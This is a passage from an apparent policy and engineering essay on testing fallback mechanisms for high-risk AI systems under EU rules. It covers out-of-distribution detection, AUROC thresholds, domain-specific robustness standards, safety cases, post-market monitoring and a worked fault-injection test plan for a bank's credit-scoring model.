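A fallback for silent failure often depends on the system detecting that an input is unlike anything in its training data. ISO/IEC's draft calls such inputs *out-of-distribution* data, such as Austrian speech given to a recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Rare words and background noise, by contrast, are difficult but within the system's intended range. The draft also counts a change in the mix of inputs as out-of-distribution, for example when a recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women has users who are 80% men.

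A change in the mix of applicants can be easy to detect. If 20% of a bank's 2,000 daily applicants are normally self-employed, the number will stay between about 345 and 455 on almost every day. A day with 500 should raise an alert, although no single application looks odd. A count like this can't detect model drift, because the applications then look the same as before.

Judging individual inputs is harder. A detector scores each input for how unfamiliar it seems, and the provider picks a threshold above which the system withholds its answer. Developers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would reach 1.

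A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be a weak trigger. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the provider accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 then catches only about a third of the unfamiliar inputs, while one with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about three quarters. An assessor should therefore ask for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches at the threshold the system will use.

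The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the provider chose for the test. A detector can reject a photograph of a cat more easily than a chest X-ray from a slightly different scanner, but a hospital is much more likely to receive the X-ray. A provider that tests its detector on cat photographs will get an excellent figure that doesn't show how well the detector would work in a hospital.

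### Standards for particular uses

Tamponi and colleagues want standards to solve the problem of choosing realistic disturbances. They compare two studies of image classifiers that detect disease. Both studies use the same broad family of neural network and measure AUROC before and after a disturbance.

The first classifier checks tissue slides for kidney cancer, and its developers tested it against six types of attack that subtly alter an image to fool the model. The other checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on American images. Reporting both classifiers as "robust" would hide that nobody in these studies tested the X-ray classifier against the attacks used on the tissue classifier.

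In the layered system that Tamponi and colleagues propose, the standard for each field would list the expected disturbances and their sources. Standards organisations would also keep a repository of recommended tests, to which providers could propose new methods and report their experience. The repository would indicate which benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes suit each kind of system.

The Commission's request to the standards organisations gives this some support. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it allows specifications for particular domains and asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. The Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general requirements that are clear enough to apply in practice, with sector-specific requirements only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for requirements to be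 both that general and that clear.

This argument is convincing for fault injection, because a test shows only how a system handles the faults it includes. A credit standard could require providers to inject a changed file format, a missing data feed and a surge of applicants from a new group, so that a bank could not pass by repeating one fault, such as unplugging the same server 300 times.

The main objection is that writing a separate standard for each use would take years more, and the committee has no public draft of the general robustness standard. The repository might be a better place to start, since an informal list of faults doesn't need to be cited in the Official Journal. It would have to be open to hospitals, banks' customers and people harmed by these systems, because providers have little reason to volunteer faults that their own products fail to detect.

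### Judging the whole system

Even if every part of a fallback passes its test, the whole may be less reliable than any one of them. Suppose the trigger catches 90% of faults, 98% of switches to the backup finish in time, and the backup works properly 95% of the times it is needed. If these rates are independent, the fallback handles 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 84%, of faults and fails on about one in six.

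Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power often organize such evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They start with the overall claim, divide it into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. For the credit model, the overall claim might be that no more than 50 applicants a year will receive a wrong rejection because of an undetected data fault. Whether that is true depends on how often faults occur, how many the check catches, and how many letters go out before someone notices a missed fault.

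Unlike a list of completed checks, this makes a missing step visible. If nobody has evidence on how often faults occur, the argument has a gap, however good the other tests are. The weakness is that the provider writes the case and wants it to succeed. An independent reviewer assigned to look for gaps would help, but internal control under Annex VI doesn't require one from outside the company.

A conformity assessment examines a product, usually before anyone depends on it, whereas DORA's yearly financial resilience tests involve the bank's real staff, suppliers and passwords. These tests can reveal problems that no provider could have found, such as the departure of the only person who knew how to start the scorecard.

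But a backup can pass a resilience test as soon as the service is running again. If the scorecard starts within ten minutes but then rejects every self-employed applicant, a team that measures only recovery time will record a good result. The bank should also check the backup's decisions during the test. The staff and data are already in place, so the extra cost would be small.

### What only use can show

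The Act requires providers to plan how they will monitor a high-risk system after sale. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the amendments, the Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the rules for credit models and police tools apply.

A provider can learn some facts only by monitoring the system in use. Before sale, it can measure how often its check catches an injected fault, but not how often real faults occur. It also can't observe how loan officers behave after many false alarms, or whether they begin to approve whatever the scorecard suggests. Faults that nobody anticipated also appear only in use, and the provider can then add them to later tests.

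ISO/IEC's draft would require developers to regularly collect representative data from live use and retest the network against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. This is straightforward for a speech recogniser, because a person can listen to the recording. It is harder for a bank, which learns late whether loans are repaid, and only for the applicants it accepted. To get representative data, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject, and accept some losses.

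If the trigger doesn't fire all year, either nothing went wrong or the trigger may have stopped working. The bank can tell which by running a few invented applications with known correct scores through the live system every morning. If a score changes when nobody has updated the model, something in the data or the software has changed. The test costs almost nothing and also works for a model on another company's servers, but it can't detect drift, since the invented applicants never change.

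### A test plan for the credit model

The credit model probably needs a published test plan more than the other three systems in the opening examples, because nobody outside the company has to check it and it typically fails without any obvious sign. Suppose a bank has built the model for its own use, which makes the bank both provider and deployer. The bank receives 2,000 applications a day, holds its rejections until the evening, and has a simple scorecard as a backup. The figures below are illustrative.

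The bank first lists the faults it expects and what should happen after each one.

| Fault | How the bank causes it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring software crashes | Stops the program in the busiest hour | The scorecard takes over within ten minutes |
| A supplier changes a file format | Divides some applicants' incomes by 12 | The data check raises an alarm, and staff confirm the fault and switch before letters go out |
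| Some data never arrives | Deletes fields for some applicants | Those applications go to a loan officer |
| The mix of applicants changes | Adds self-employed applicants to a past day | Staff receive an alert and compare error rates by group |
| Old patterns stop holding | Runs a model trained before a rise in interest rates on loans made after it | The review of repayments restricts the model |

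The bank runs these tests on a copy of the system, using past applications. To show with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 1% of cases when the format changes, it needs 300 varied trials with no miss. It needs a similar number for missing data. The chance that at least one claim is wrong grows with the number of claims, to as much as 25% for five. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 460 trials per claim instead of 300. A computer can replay a past day in minutes, so the bank may as well run the extra trials.

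The provider can't produce 460 independent rises in interest rates. It may have only two or three historical examples of that fault, so an honest technical file would describe what happened in each without giving a percentage.

Next, the bank runs the check on normal days to count false alarms. In the earlier cost example, switching automatically to the scorecard was worthwhile only if the alarm sounded on at most one normal day in 47. About 140 normal days without an alarm would show at 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is that low. The bank has to be fairly sure those days were normal, so it has to check its records for faults that nobody noticed at the time.

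The bank then times the switch. It should start timing when the fault begins and stop when the last affected application is on hold or with the scorecard, because a backup that starts promptly doesn't help if the bank has already mailed 300 wrong rejections. The average time is of little use because the slow switches do the harm. If 59 varied runs all finish before the evening deadline, the bank can be 95% confident that at least 95% of switches will meet it.

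The bank should test the scorecard separately. If it gets 5% of 1,000 past applications wrong, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. If only 100 of those applicants were self-employed, the margin for them is more than four points, which is too wide to show that the scorecard treats them acceptably. The bank should therefore deliberately include more self-employed applicants in the test. It should also test the scorecard on the applications that triggered the alarms, because a surge of unusual applicants may cause both methods to make more errors.

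Finally, the bank holds a drill on an ordinary working day, without telling the loan officers in advance. The scorecard makes the decisions, staff handle the cases it can't, and someone counts the applications still waiting at six o'clock. At the error rates in the earlier example, 5% for the scorecard and 2% for the model when it works properly, a full day on the scorecard would produce about 60 extra wrong decisions. The bank can avoid most of that harm by also running the model and having a person review every case where the two disagree before the letters go out. Loan officers taking part in the drill should not do these reviews, because the extra work would distort the six o'clock count.

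The drill should end with staff switching back to the model and identifying everyone the simulated fault affected. The bank picks a past day, pretends the fault began at 11 a.m., and asks staff to find and rerun every application scored after that time. If the logs don't show which version of the data each score used, staff won't be able to do this, and the bank will find out when no applicant is waiting for a corrected letter.

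If the bank later sells the model to a smaller lender, the format test results apply to the lender only if its data arrives in the same format. The lender has to repeat the drill either way, because its own loan officers are part of the backup.
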